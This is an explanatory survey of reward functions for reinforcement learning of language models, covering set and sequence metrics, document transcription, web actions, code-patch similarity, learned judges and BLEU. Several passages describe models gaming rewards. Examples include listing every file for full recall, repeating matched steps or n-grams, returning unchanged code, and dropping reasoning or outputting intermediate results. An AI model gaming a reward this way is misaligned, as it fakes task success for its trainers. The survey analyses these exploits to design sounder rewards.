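Suppose a model has to list the files that need changing to fix a bug, in any order. Let TP be the number of correct files it lists, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number it misses. The usual scores are:

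precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The Jaccard score is IoU applied to sets, and the crop score used by Dong and colleagues is F1 with a lower weight on FP. If the project has 100 files and the fix involves four of them, the scores are:

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct files | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
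| All four and one wrong file | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Three correct files and one wrong file | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| One correct file | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| All 100 files | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If the reward is recall, a model can earn full reward on every bug by listing every file in the project, because wrong files aren't penalized. Precision doesn't penalize missing files, so a model can earn full reward by naming only the one file it is sure of.

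F1 and Jaccard penalise both kinds of error. They always rank two outputs in the same order, since F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, but they differ slightly in how much guessing they encourage. Suppose the model is sure of one of the four files and is considering a second. Adding it raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is above 20%, and the expected Jaccard score if that chance is above about 17%. Adding it raises expected recall at any chance above zero, and lowers expected precision unless the file is certain to be correct.

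When the reference set is empty, for example because a text contains no names to extract, an empty output is correct and should normally earn 1. The formulas give 0/0 in this case, and a program that returns 0 instead scores the correct answer as wrong.

### Three scores for a sequence

If order matters, three common scores are:

- **Edit similarity** is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence.
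- **Common subsequence** is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the length of the reference. The LCS is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- **Correct prefix** is the number of items that match before the first mistake, divided by the length of the reference.

For the reference A B C D E F, they give:

| Output | Edit similarity | Common subsequence | Correct prefix |
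|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E X | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A B C X E F | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| B C D E F | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| D E F A B C | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A B C D E F, then six extra items | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The prefix score suits tasks in which one wrong step invalidates everything after it, but it gives 0 to an output whose only mistake is omitting the first item. Edit similarity suits copying tasks, where one mistake doesn't affect the rest of the output. *POCA* (2026), which trains models to draw legible text in images, uses it because an all-or-nothing score gave 0 to partly correct text. But edit similarity treats a moved block as if it were entirely wrong. The common subsequence score penalizes moved blocks less and, like recall, ignores extra items. SWE-RL scores code patches with another measure, from Python's difflib module, which is based on matching blocks.

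### Exact match against prefix credit

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compares an exact-match reward with a prefix reward on two puzzles that each have a single correct sequence. In Activity Scheduling, the model selects as many non-overlapping activities as possible and lists them by finishing time. In Longest Increasing Subsequence, it selects the longest series of rows whose values keep rising. If the rows contain 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the answer is rows 3, 4 and 5. In both puzzles, the model also states how many items it selected.

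The exact-match reward is 1 for the correct sequence and 0 for any other. The prefix reward is

max(0, m/L − 0.1·w)

where m is the number of matching items before the first mistake, L is the length of the correct sequence, and w is 1 if the output has the wrong length and 0 otherwise. In the example, the output "3, 4" earns 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.57. The output "4, 5" earns 0, although it is just as long and both rows belong to the answer.

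The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and eight rollouts per puzzle. It then sampled 256 answers to each test puzzle and checked whether the most common one was correct:

| Puzzle and answer checked | Without a sequence reward | Exact match | Prefix credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, sequence | 34% | 72% | 71% |
| Scheduling, number of items | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Increasing rows, sequence | 8% | 42% | 40% |
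| Increasing rows, number of items | 58% | 63% | 70% |

Prefix credit barely changed sequence accuracy, although it helped with the number of items in the second puzzle. Most of the gain came from checking the sequence at all. The number of items is a small integer that a model can often guess. When the reward on the second puzzle checked only that number, the model soon began answering without writing out its reasoning.

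Alam and Rastogi doubt that the higher scores reflect better reasoning, and their evidence is stronger for the scheduling puzzle. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, then takes each one in turn that doesn't overlap with the last one taken. The trained models often began with a "sorted" list, but only about 2% of these lists were in exactly the right order. This alone is weak evidence, because swapping two activities that don't appear in the final schedule does no harm. However, the longest correctly ordered part covered on average only 52% of the list after exact-match training and 44% after prefix training, so it is very unlikely that the models built their schedules from these lists.

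For the other puzzle, the team tried to predict the model's stated number from features of the table, such as the longest run of rising values. These features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's answers, but 78% after exact-match training and 84% after prefix training. The team takes this as a sign of shortcuts, but a model that reasoned correctly would also give predictable answers, because some of the features come from patience sorting, an algorithm that solves the puzzle exactly.

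Rewarding the sorting step directly did not help. With a reward only for a correctly sorted list, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy recovered if the team switched to a reward for the right number after 10 updates, but not if it switched after 30. Averaging the sorting reward with rewards for the number and the sequence avoided the collapse, but did not improve the sorting or the final answers.

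### Transcribing documents: edit distance or small tests

In document transcription, a model converts the text, formulas and tables in an image of a page into a format such as Markdown. Edit similarity to a reference transcript is the obvious reward.

*Infinity-Parser* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds up three scores. The similarity score matches each paragraph of the output with at most one paragraph of the reference and averages the edit similarity of the matches. The count score is 1 − |N − N′|/N, where N and N′ are the numbers of paragraphs in the reference and the output. The order score is 1 minus the share of paragraph pairs that appear in the wrong order.

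They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 43,000 documents and tested it on OmniDocBench, a benchmark of varied documents. The average edit distance on English pages fell from 0.220 to 0.169 with edit similarity alone as the reward, to 0.159 with the count score added, and to 0.141 with all three. Supervised fine-tuning on the same documents reached only 0.198. The test also used edit distance, so it could not reveal errors that edit distance misses.

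Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, argue that edit distance often misjudges pages, for example when they contain captions. Suppose a page has two 200-character passages that belong together and a 100-character caption, which the reference puts first. One output puts the caption last, which is equally good, and another puts it between the passages, where it interrupts the text. Moving the caption takes 100 deletions and 100 insertions in either case, so both outputs have an edit similarity of about 0.6. The order score from *Infinity-Parser* does even worse here, giving 0.33 to the good page and 0.67 to the interrupted one.

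Formulas cause similar trouble. In LaTeX, "\frac{a}{b}" and "a \over b" produce the same fraction, but their edit similarity is only 0.09. Changing the b in the first version to d makes the formula wrong, yet its similarity to the original is 0.91.

Poznanski and colleagues therefore use small pass/fail tests, which check whether a phrase appears, whether the page number is absent, whether one sentence comes before another, whether a table cell has the right neighbour, and whether a formula looks right once rendered. To produce the tests automatically, they had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate real pages as HTML, at about 12 cents a page. They generated both the page images and the tests from this HTML, so the tests still match the images if Claude misreads the original page. This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages.

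Each test is pass or fail, and the reward is the share of a page's tests that the output passes, so passing four of six earns 0.67. Unlike edit distance, the tests check only what matters and don't penalize harmless variation. They also miss any error that no test covers, and with about 14 tests per page there must be many such errors.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 78.3 on olmOCR-Bench, which consists of the same kinds of tests. The final model scored 82.4. The largest gain was on arXiv papers, from 70.8 to 83.0, and the score on tables rose from 77.9 to 84.9. Part of the improvement may come from averaging the weights of six training runs. Infinity-Parser, trained with edit distance, has a reported score of 82.5 on the same benchmark. Edit distance can therefore produce a model that passes such tests, but the similar scores don't show that the two rewards are equally good,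 because the models differ in their data and starting points.

*DocPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, makes a more direct comparison. It kept edit similarity for plain text but tried other rewards for formulas and tables. For formulas, the reward is 0 if the LaTeX code doesn't compile. Otherwise, 80% of it depends on whether a small language model judges the formula equivalent to the reference, and 20% on edit similarity. For tables, the reward uses tree edit distance, which treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. A structural change adds 2 to the distance, and a change to a cell's content adds 1. The scores below are out of 100, and the second set of each type is the team's own collection of difficult cases.

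| Reward | Formulas | Difficult formulas | Tables | Difficult tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 83.2 |
| Edit similarity of the code | 92.9 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| Reward designed for the type | 93.9 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 87.2 |

Using edit similarity as the reward improved results on tables, barely changed them on ordinary formulas, and slightly lowered them on difficult ones. Rewards designed specifically for tables or formulas did better throughout. The table test uses tree edit distance, which favours the reward based on the same measure. The formula test doesn't have this problem because it compares rendered characters.

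*DocPO* reports that raising each similarity score to a power, which grew during training from 1 towards 9, improved results further, for example from 87.7 to 92.9 on difficult formulas. It explains that nearly correct outputs otherwise have almost the same score and so produce small advantages. That explanation is doubtful, since GRPO already magnifies small differences. In a group with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, the ninth power changes the best output's advantage only from 0.85 to 0.94. The power has more effect when scores vary widely. With scores of 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, it raises the best output's advantage from 1.01 to 1.58 and lowers the second-best's from 0.67 to 0.14. The power may therefore help mainly by concentrating the reward on the best output.

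Both pass/fail tests and distances remain in use. *TexOCR* (2026) and *LightOnOCR* (2026) use pass/fail tests, and TexOCR also tests whether citations and cross-references work. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) uses a different distance for each type: edit distance for text, a comparison of rendered characters for formulas, tree edit distance for tables and IoU for layout. It seems sensible for most designers to start with edit similarity for plain text and a comparison of structure or appearance for everything else. Tests are worth adding where several layouts are acceptable.

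### Comparing records and actions field by field

An invoice record or a command to a browser consists of named fields. Comparing it as text gives every character the same weight. Suppose the correct action is click_element_by_index(18) and the model writes click_element_by_index(19). The edit similarity is 0.96, but 18 and 19 may refer to "Cancel" and "Pay now". Writing "1000" instead of "100" adds only one character, but in a price limit it is a serious mistake.

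A field-by-field comparison first parses both records and pairs their fields by name. It then compares each pair using a measure that suits the field, such as equality for an identifier, numerical distance for a measurement, or text similarity for a free-text comment. The schema rewards in text-to-SQL likewise compare table and column names rather than the text of the whole query.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, use such a comparison to train models that operate websites. In each of about 4,500 recorded situations, the model proposes eight actions, and a program compares them with a verified action without running them. The program first checks whether the type of action is the same, then compares the fields that matter most for that type. It uses text similarity only inside a field that it has already matched. The result is one of four rewards:

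| Reward | Click | Type text | Open an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | everything matches | everything matches | everything matches |
| 0.7 | right element, a minor setting differs | right box, similar text | right site and page, the query part may differ |
| 0.3 | wrong element | wrong box or dissimilar text | wrong destination |
| 0 | wrong type of action or invalid output | wrong type of action or invalid output | wrong type of action or invalid output |

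Clicking element 19 instead of 18 now earns 0.3. But typing "1000" instead of "100" into the right box could earn 0.7 if the program's threshold for text similarity is lenient. Comparing numbers as numbers would solve this. An address with the wrong date can also earn 0.7, because travel sites often put the date in the query part of the address.

The levels are at least 0.3 apart because of a filter that discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.10. If seven of eight rollouts receive one level and the eighth receives the next, the standard deviation (computed with G − 1) is the gap divided by √8. A gap of 0.3 gives 0.106, just above the threshold, but a gap of 0.25 would give only 0.088. Without the filter, the size of the gap would make no difference to such a group under GRPO.

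A second filter keeps a group of rollouts only if at least one reward is 0.55 or more, which in practice means 0.7 or 1.0 for a single action. Without it, a click on the wrong element would receive a large positive advantage if the other seven rollouts were even worse. For some of the discarded groups, the model instead learns by directly imitating the correct action, with a small weight.

When a step contains several actions, Liu and colleagues combine their rewards with a weighted soft F1, which adds up reward levels instead of counting matches as ordinary F1 does. The unweighted form is twice the sum of the levels divided by the total number of actions in the output and the reference. If the reference has two actions and the output has three, with two earning 1.0 and 0.7 and the third matching nothing, the score is 2 × (1.0 + 0.7) / (3 + 2) = 0.68.

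Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.4% to 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. With the same reward and data but without the second filter and the imitation, the model reached 62.7%. No run used exact match or text similarity in place of the four levels, so how much the levels contribute is unknown. The comparison with the recorded action also gives no credit for a different action that would work, such as using the search box instead of a menu. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Running the actions in a real browser would remove it.

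### Preventing credit for repetition

A score made up of many small matches can reward a model for repeating one of them. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", which contains four trigrams (sequences of three words), and the reward counts how many trigrams in the output also occur in the reference. An output that consists of "the cat sat" four times scores four out of four. Counting each distinct trigram only once reduces the score to one out of four. BLEU, a metric for translations, deals with this by capping the count of each sequence.

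*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct sequences for this reason. It rewards a model for reproducing the rest of a text from its beginning, on the theory that this is easier for texts in the model's training data. The rewards are the common subsequence score and the shares of the reference's distinct tokens and distinct n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that appear in the output. Repetition earns nothing extra, but because all three rewards measure recall, a long output with many different words can still score well. Such rewards therefore need a limit on length or a term for precision.

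Document models have the same problem because they sometimes write one line over and over. In *Infinity-Parser*, each reference paragraph can match only one output paragraph, and the count score penalises the surplus. The count score has no lower limit. If the reference has 10 paragraphs and the output has 40, the score is −2, which can dominate the rewards in its group. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) handles repetitive and overlong outputs with a separate reward, and olmOCR 2 includes a test for long repeated n-grams.

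If each step is rewarded for resembling a step in a successful rollout, an agent can collect extra reward by repeating whole actions. Suppose the task is to heat an apple. A successful rollout goes to the fridge, opens it, takes the apple and heats it in the microwave, while a failed rollout opens and closes the fridge ten times. The failed rollout would be rewarded all ten times it opened the fridge.

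Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, prevent this with a method called SCPO. Its reference is the longest successful rollout in the group, so it needs no stored solution. A separate network, which training leaves unchanged, rates the similarity M of each failed step to each reference step from 0 to 1. A failed step earns credit only if M is at least 0.6 and the matching reference step lies beyond every step already credited. The credit is

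(M − 0.4) / 0.6

so a similarity of 0.7 earns 0.5. In the example, opening the fridge earns credit once, and the next credit requires taking the apple. The total credit cannot exceed the number of reference steps, however long the failed rollout is. SCPO also leaves the comparison between whole rollouts unchanged, so a failed rollout still counts as a failure there.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SCPO succeeded in 93.7% of cases, compared with 90.1% when trained without the forward-only rule. The standard deviations over three runs were 4.1 and 1.6 points, so the overall difference could be chance. The drop was larger on tasks that involve two objects, from 90.9% to 77.8%. On these tasks, one would expect a model trained without the rule to repeat the first half instead of starting the second.

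"Forward" refers only to the order of the reference steps. By default, SCPO goes through the failed steps in an order based on text length rather than chronologically. The training software had already produced this order to balance the load between processors. It worked slightly better than chronological order, which reached 90.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that chronological order uses up credit on early, routine steps. Because the default order is based on length, the rule doesn't strictly measure progress over time, and its most dependable effect is to cap the credit for repetition.

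SCPO depends on a similarity rating that reflects progress. Progress is fairly easy to detect when a step changes the agent's location or the object it holds. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, SCPO brought no clear improvement, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the network's inability to distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly wrong one.

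## Scoring code patches by similarity to a reference patch

In February 2025, Wei and colleagues at Meta published SWE-RL, one of the first large reinforcement learning runs on real software bugs. They rewarded each patch only for its similarity to the one a developer had written. Similarity looks like a poor reward for code, because a patch can differ from a correct one by a single character and fail.

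### Why SWE-RL did not run tests

A patch is a set of changes to a program's files. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, a user reports a problem in an issue, a developer proposes a patch in a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it. The issue and the merged patch therefore provide a problem and a reference answer. SWE-RL gave the model the issue and the relevant code, let it reason and write a patch, and compared that patch with the merged one.

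Running the project's tests would have measured correctness more directly, but it requires a working copy of the project as it was at the time, with the right version of every library it depends on. Programmers usually store such a set-up as a Docker image. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan et al., 2025) cites a figure of about seven minutes of human work per image, even with a language model's help. SWE-RL trained for 1,600 steps with 32 problems per step, or up to 51,200 problems. Building an image for each would have taken up to about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

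The run also sampled 16 patches per problem, or 819,200 in total. At a minute per test run, testing them all in a single container would take about 19 months. Running hundreds of containers at once is faster, but Xu and colleagues report that containers tend to crash under such loads. Each test run also needs a time limit, in case a patch loops forever, and that limit can reject correct patches in projects with slow tests. Comparing the text of a short patch with the reference patch takes a fraction of a second and needs no set-up.

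### The reward and the results

A malformed answer gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is the similarity between the model's patch and the merged one, as computed by SequenceMatcher from Python's difflib module. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on this reward with GRPO. The model then solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that uses hidden tests to check whether a patch works. That was a strong result for a model of its size in early 2025. By the end of the year, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.6% with a newer model.

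The 41.0% result also depended on tests, though not during training. For each issue, the system sampled 500 patches and ran tests to choose which to submit. With one attempt per issue, and with the files that needed changing included in the prompt, the model solved 34.8%. Training on bug fixes also improved its results on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, whereas supervised fine-tuning made them worse on average.

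Wei and colleagues repeated the training with exact match in place of similarity. The average reward was still close to zero at the end because the model almost never reproduced a merged patch exactly. Even so, this model solved 29.0% in the single-attempt test, compared with 5.4% for the untrained model. Most of that gain probably came from learning the format. The share of answers in the required format rose from 12.2% to 94.2%, presumably because of the penalty for malformed answers. Training with similarity hardly improved the format further, so its additional gain of 5.8 points over exact match must have come mainly from better patches.

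### How difflib computes the score

Peters, in *difflib*, the module's official documentation, describes the algorithm. It finds the longest block of characters that occurs in both texts. It then does the same with the two pieces to the left of that block and with the two pieces to the right, and continues until the remaining pieces have nothing in common. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the length of both texts together, then

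similarity = 2M / T

Suppose the reference is "return a + b", which has 12 characters. One output subtracts instead of adding, and another adds the two numbers with Python's sum function:

| Output | Correct? | Matching blocks | M | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a - b | no | "return a " and " b" | 9 + 2 = 11 | 24 | 22/24 = 0.92 |
| return sum((a, b)) | yes | "return ", "a" and " b" | 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 | 30 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

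The wrong output scores much higher, so training would favour it over the correct one.

The score may also depend on which text comes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The two words share no block longer than one letter, so the algorithm picks the match that starts earliest in the first text. When "tide" comes first, that match is the t, and no letters follow the t in "diet" to allow another match. When "diet" comes first, the match is the d, and the e can still match after it. A reward function should therefore always pass the model's patch and the reference in the same order.

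The other detail is that, by default, if the second text has at least 200 items, difflib treats an item as junk when its repeats make up more than 1% of the text. This is reasonable when the items are lines of a file, since blank lines are weak evidence of whether two files match. When the items are characters, the rule applies to spaces and most of the common letters, so scores can change abruptly once a reference patch reaches 200 characters. Setting autojunk to False turns the rule off.

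### Why a flawed score can still help

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage patches that solve the problem differently from the developer. Patches often differ from the developer's. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a system that submitted 298 patches for 300 security flaws. None exactly matched its reference patch, and the average Jaccard score of the changed lines was only 0.12. An exact-match reward would have given all 298 patches 0, whether or not they worked.

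High similarity to the reference patch can even be a sign that the model memorised it. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, uses a metric that combines the wording of a patch with the control flow and data flow of the surrounding code. It classifies any patch that scores above 0.75 as memorised, on the assumption that a model would rarely come so close to the developer's patch without having seen it. A similarity reward gives these patches its highest values.

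Training can still work if correct patches score higher on average than wrong ones. Suppose the correct patches for a bug have an average similarity of 0.55, the wrong ones average 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.15. Under GRPO, the average advantage of the correct patches is then 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 higher than that of the wrong ones, so training favours them even though some wrong patches outscore some correct ones. If a quarter of the patches are correct, perfectly reliable tests would give a difference of 2.31. Similarity therefore provides less than a third of the signal on this bug, but it also produces an update when every patch fails, whereas tests would give all the patches the same reward and produce no update.

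Similarity may be informative mainly because it shows whether the model changed the right place. Patches usually include some unchanged lines around each change (difflib's default is three before and three after). If the comparison covers six such lines totaling 180 characters, the two outputs in the table score 0.995 and 0.974, while a patch to an unrelated function would score far lower. Most of the reward then depends on finding the code that needs changing, which a model has to do before it can fix anything.

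The developers' personal habits may also partly cancel out over tens of thousands of bugs. One developer will have written "+" where another used "sum", but nearly all of them will have changed code related to the problem. SWE-RL's experiments don't show how much either effect contributed.

### Comparing structure or meaning

One way to address the weaknesses of text comparison is to compare the structure of the code as well. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) does this for security flaws, where reliable tests are often unavailable, according to Masud and colleagues. Its reward combines comparisons of tokens, syntax trees (which represent how the parts of a program fit together), and dependencies between variables. A patch that does not parse earns 0.

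Comparing structure is less sensitive to layout and naming, but it would not correct the ranking in the table, because "a - b" has the same structure as "a + b" and the call to sum does not. Like recall, the syntax-tree score does not penalise unnecessary code, because it measures only the share of the reference's subtrees that occur in the output.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, instead use a language model to compare the patches' meaning, partly to avoid containers, which they say had limited earlier work to about 10,000 problems. The judge, Kimi-Dev-72B, receives the model's patch and the reference and answers whether they are equivalent. The reward is the probability it assigns to "YES". Three kinds of patch bypass the judge. A patch identical to the reference gets a reward of 1, one that cannot be parsed gets −1, and one that leaves the code unchanged gets 0.

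The rule for unchanged code prevents a model from earning a reward by returning the original code. Suppose the original is "return a - b" and the fix is "return a + b". If the reward function compares the model's code with the fixed code character by character, a model that returns the original earns 0.92. The smaller the necessary fix, the higher this reward. Comparing only the changes avoids the problem, since a patch without changes has nothing in common with the reference. The rule is easy to evade, though, because adding a space or a comment makes the code differ from the original. Removing comments and extra spaces before the check would make it stricter.

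The team also tested whether the judge was worth using by training a 14-billion-parameter model with each of two rewards, difflib-style text similarity and the judge's probability. They ran each version once with the scores unchanged and once with every score below 0.5 set to 0. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues each model solved, both on average over four attempts and at least once in four attempts. For the first two result columns, the prompt contained exactly the files that needed changing, and for the last two, it contained the four files a search ranked highest.

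| Reward | Right files, average | Right files, once in four | Search results, average | Search results, once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text similarity, 0 below 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Judge, 0 below 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

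All four rewards helped, especially when the model worked from search results, where the average rose by 2.4 to 3.5 points. The differences between the rewards were much smaller. Without the cut-off, the average with the judge was higher than with text similarity by 0.4 points when the model had the right files (two issues out of 500) and by 1.1 points when it had search results. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points from sampling alone, and a second training run could shift the results further.

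Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is unreliable, while the judge's low scores are still informative. This is plausible because two unrelated patches share keywords and brackets by chance. The cut-off did raise all four results for text similarity and lower three of the four for the judge. But it changed the averages by at most 0.4 points, and the four results describe the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmations.

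The team trained its final models with the judge that had no cut-off. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1% and an 8-billion-parameter model from 31.6% to 37.2%. The choice of comparison seems to have mattered less than having some usable reward for problems without tests.

### The return to tests

Where containers are available, tests have since become the usual reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that learned to fix GitHub issues with one container per rollout. The model worked as an agent in each container, able to explore the project and edit files over many turns, and the project's tests determined a binary reward for its final patch. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) also runs the tests, but adds credit for the share that pass. SWE-RL is an exception to this pattern among the systems that Masud and colleagues surveyed for this kind of task.

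*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses both approaches in turn. Most of its repair problems have no container, so in the first stage a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges the quality of each patch. The update excludes problems for which no patch scores above 0.5, because they had made training less stable. This stage raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 41.9% to 44.3% when the model wrote patches directly, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent.

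The second stage trains the agent on problems that do have containers, with tests as the reward and 64 rollouts per problem. Even if the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, just 4% of these groups will contain no success. But sampling takes a lot of compute because each rollout can take up to 200 turns.

Similarity is still used to reward properties that have no test. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model to insert bugs into working code and another to repair them. Unit tests can show that a bug breaks the program, but not that it resembles the mistakes people make. The first model therefore gets a small extra reward if its change is similar to real bugs in a reference set. To make this comparison, a separate network turns each change into a list of numbers. The reward function subtracts a running average of the similarity, so only bugs that are more realistic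 than usual earn a bonus. The team found this more stable than using the similarity directly, since its typical level can drift during training.

### Tests compared with learned judges

Tests also have weaknesses. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that the reward is still sparse, because a long series of actions receives a single verdict at the end. Shum and colleagues add that tests from real projects can be so specific that they reject valid fixes, or can be unrelated to the issue. They therefore trained a judge, SWE-RM, which reads everything an agent did on an issue and estimates the probability that its patch resolves it. Unlike the judge in Nemotron-Cascade, SWE-RM needs no reference patch.

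They then trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The combined reward adds the judge's score s, between 0 and 1, to a value that depends on the tests:

R = 1 + s, if the patch passes the tests

R = s, if it fails

R = −0.5 + s, if the agent does not finish

A failing patch can never earn more than a passing one, so the judge mainly ranks patches with the same test result. With this reward the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The difference amounts to 15 issues, with one attempt at each, and could partly be chance. However, the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

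| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Weaker judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The judge alone did about as well as tests alone on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, performance with the judge alone improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues attribute the lower plateau to errors in the judge's scores.

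The last row shows how much depends on the judge. In an earlier comparison, two judges were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The judge that caused the collapse had an AUC (the probability of scoring a random successful attempt above a random failed one) that was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was about three times as large.

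Shum and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration both matter, but their experiment can't separate their effects. Ranking seems more likely to explain the result. The team used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also normalises rewards within each group, so a uniformly over-optimistic judge would give the same advantages as a well-calibrated one. Miscalibration can still do harm if it differs between attempts at the same problem.

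Xu and colleagues rely entirely on a judge, R4P, which compares up to four patches for the same issue and predicts which are correct. It agrees with the tests on 72.2% of patches and takes less than a second per patch, about a fiftieth of the time that tests need. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, J would be about 0.44, well above the level at which a model stops learning. An agent trained only on R4P's verdicts solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified. That is well below the results of Shum and colleagues, but the agent could not run code while it worked, so the reward may not be the main reason for the gap.

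*BoostAPR* (2026) gives its judge only the patch and not the bug it is meant to fix, so that the judge can't learn to give high scores just because a bug is easy. This also prevents the judge from checking whether the patch addresses the bug. It can detect careless code, but it can't determine whether a function should return a + b or a − b.

Learned judges also need tests for their training data. SWE-RM and R4P both learned from patches that tests had labelled, and SWE-RM needed many such patches. With 500 training examples, its calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Once trained, a judge can score patches for any number of issues without containers. A team that has merged patches but no test results can't train such a judge, but it can use an existing one or score patches by text similarity. The small differences in the Nemotron-Cascade experiment suggest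 that text similarity is a reasonable place to start.

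## Scoring free text against a reference answer

A reward for prose depends more heavily on the reference answer than a reward for a code patch does, because nobody can run a translation, a summary or an explanation to see whether it works. The reward function can count the words that the output shares with the reference, use a second model to compare the two texts' meanings, or measure the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference. Counting shared words takes the least compute and works better than people generally expect.

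### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU comes from machine translation. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting each at most as often as the reference contains it. The score is then

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is the brevity penalty, which BLEU needs because precision ignores missing words. If the output has c words and the reference r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, so an output half as long as the reference can score at most 0.37. With several references, an n-gram counts if any of them contains it.

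ROUGE-L, a metric for summaries, uses the longest common subsequence of words between the candidate and the reference. If the subsequence has L words, the candidate has c and the reference has r, the score is usually 2L/(c + r), which is the F1 of precision L/c and recall L/r.

The example reference is "The bridge opened in 1937 and carries six lanes of traffic". One output gets the year wrong, and another is a correct paraphrase. The last column gives a plain word F1, which ignores word order.

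| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1957 and carries six lanes of traffic | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Since 1937, traffic has crossed the bridge on six lanes | 6/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

All three metrics score the wrong answer higher than the paraphrase. BLEU gives the paraphrase 0 because it multiplies four precisions, and one of them being zero makes the product zero. Most programs therefore smooth the precisions. Adding 1 to every numerator and denominator gives 0.73 for the wrong answer and 0.21 for the paraphrase, which is less extreme but keeps the same order.

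Researchers trained translation systems directly on BLEU for many years. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this training was often unstable and could make the text worse. Studies also found that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgements of translations, summaries and answers to questions. By the time reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards became popular for mathematics, few people considered BLEU a serious reward for general writing.

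### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues tested that view on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses. The dataset has no reference answers, so the team had other language models write them. A metric agrees with the user if it gives the preferred response the higher score.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer response | 65.1% |
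| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
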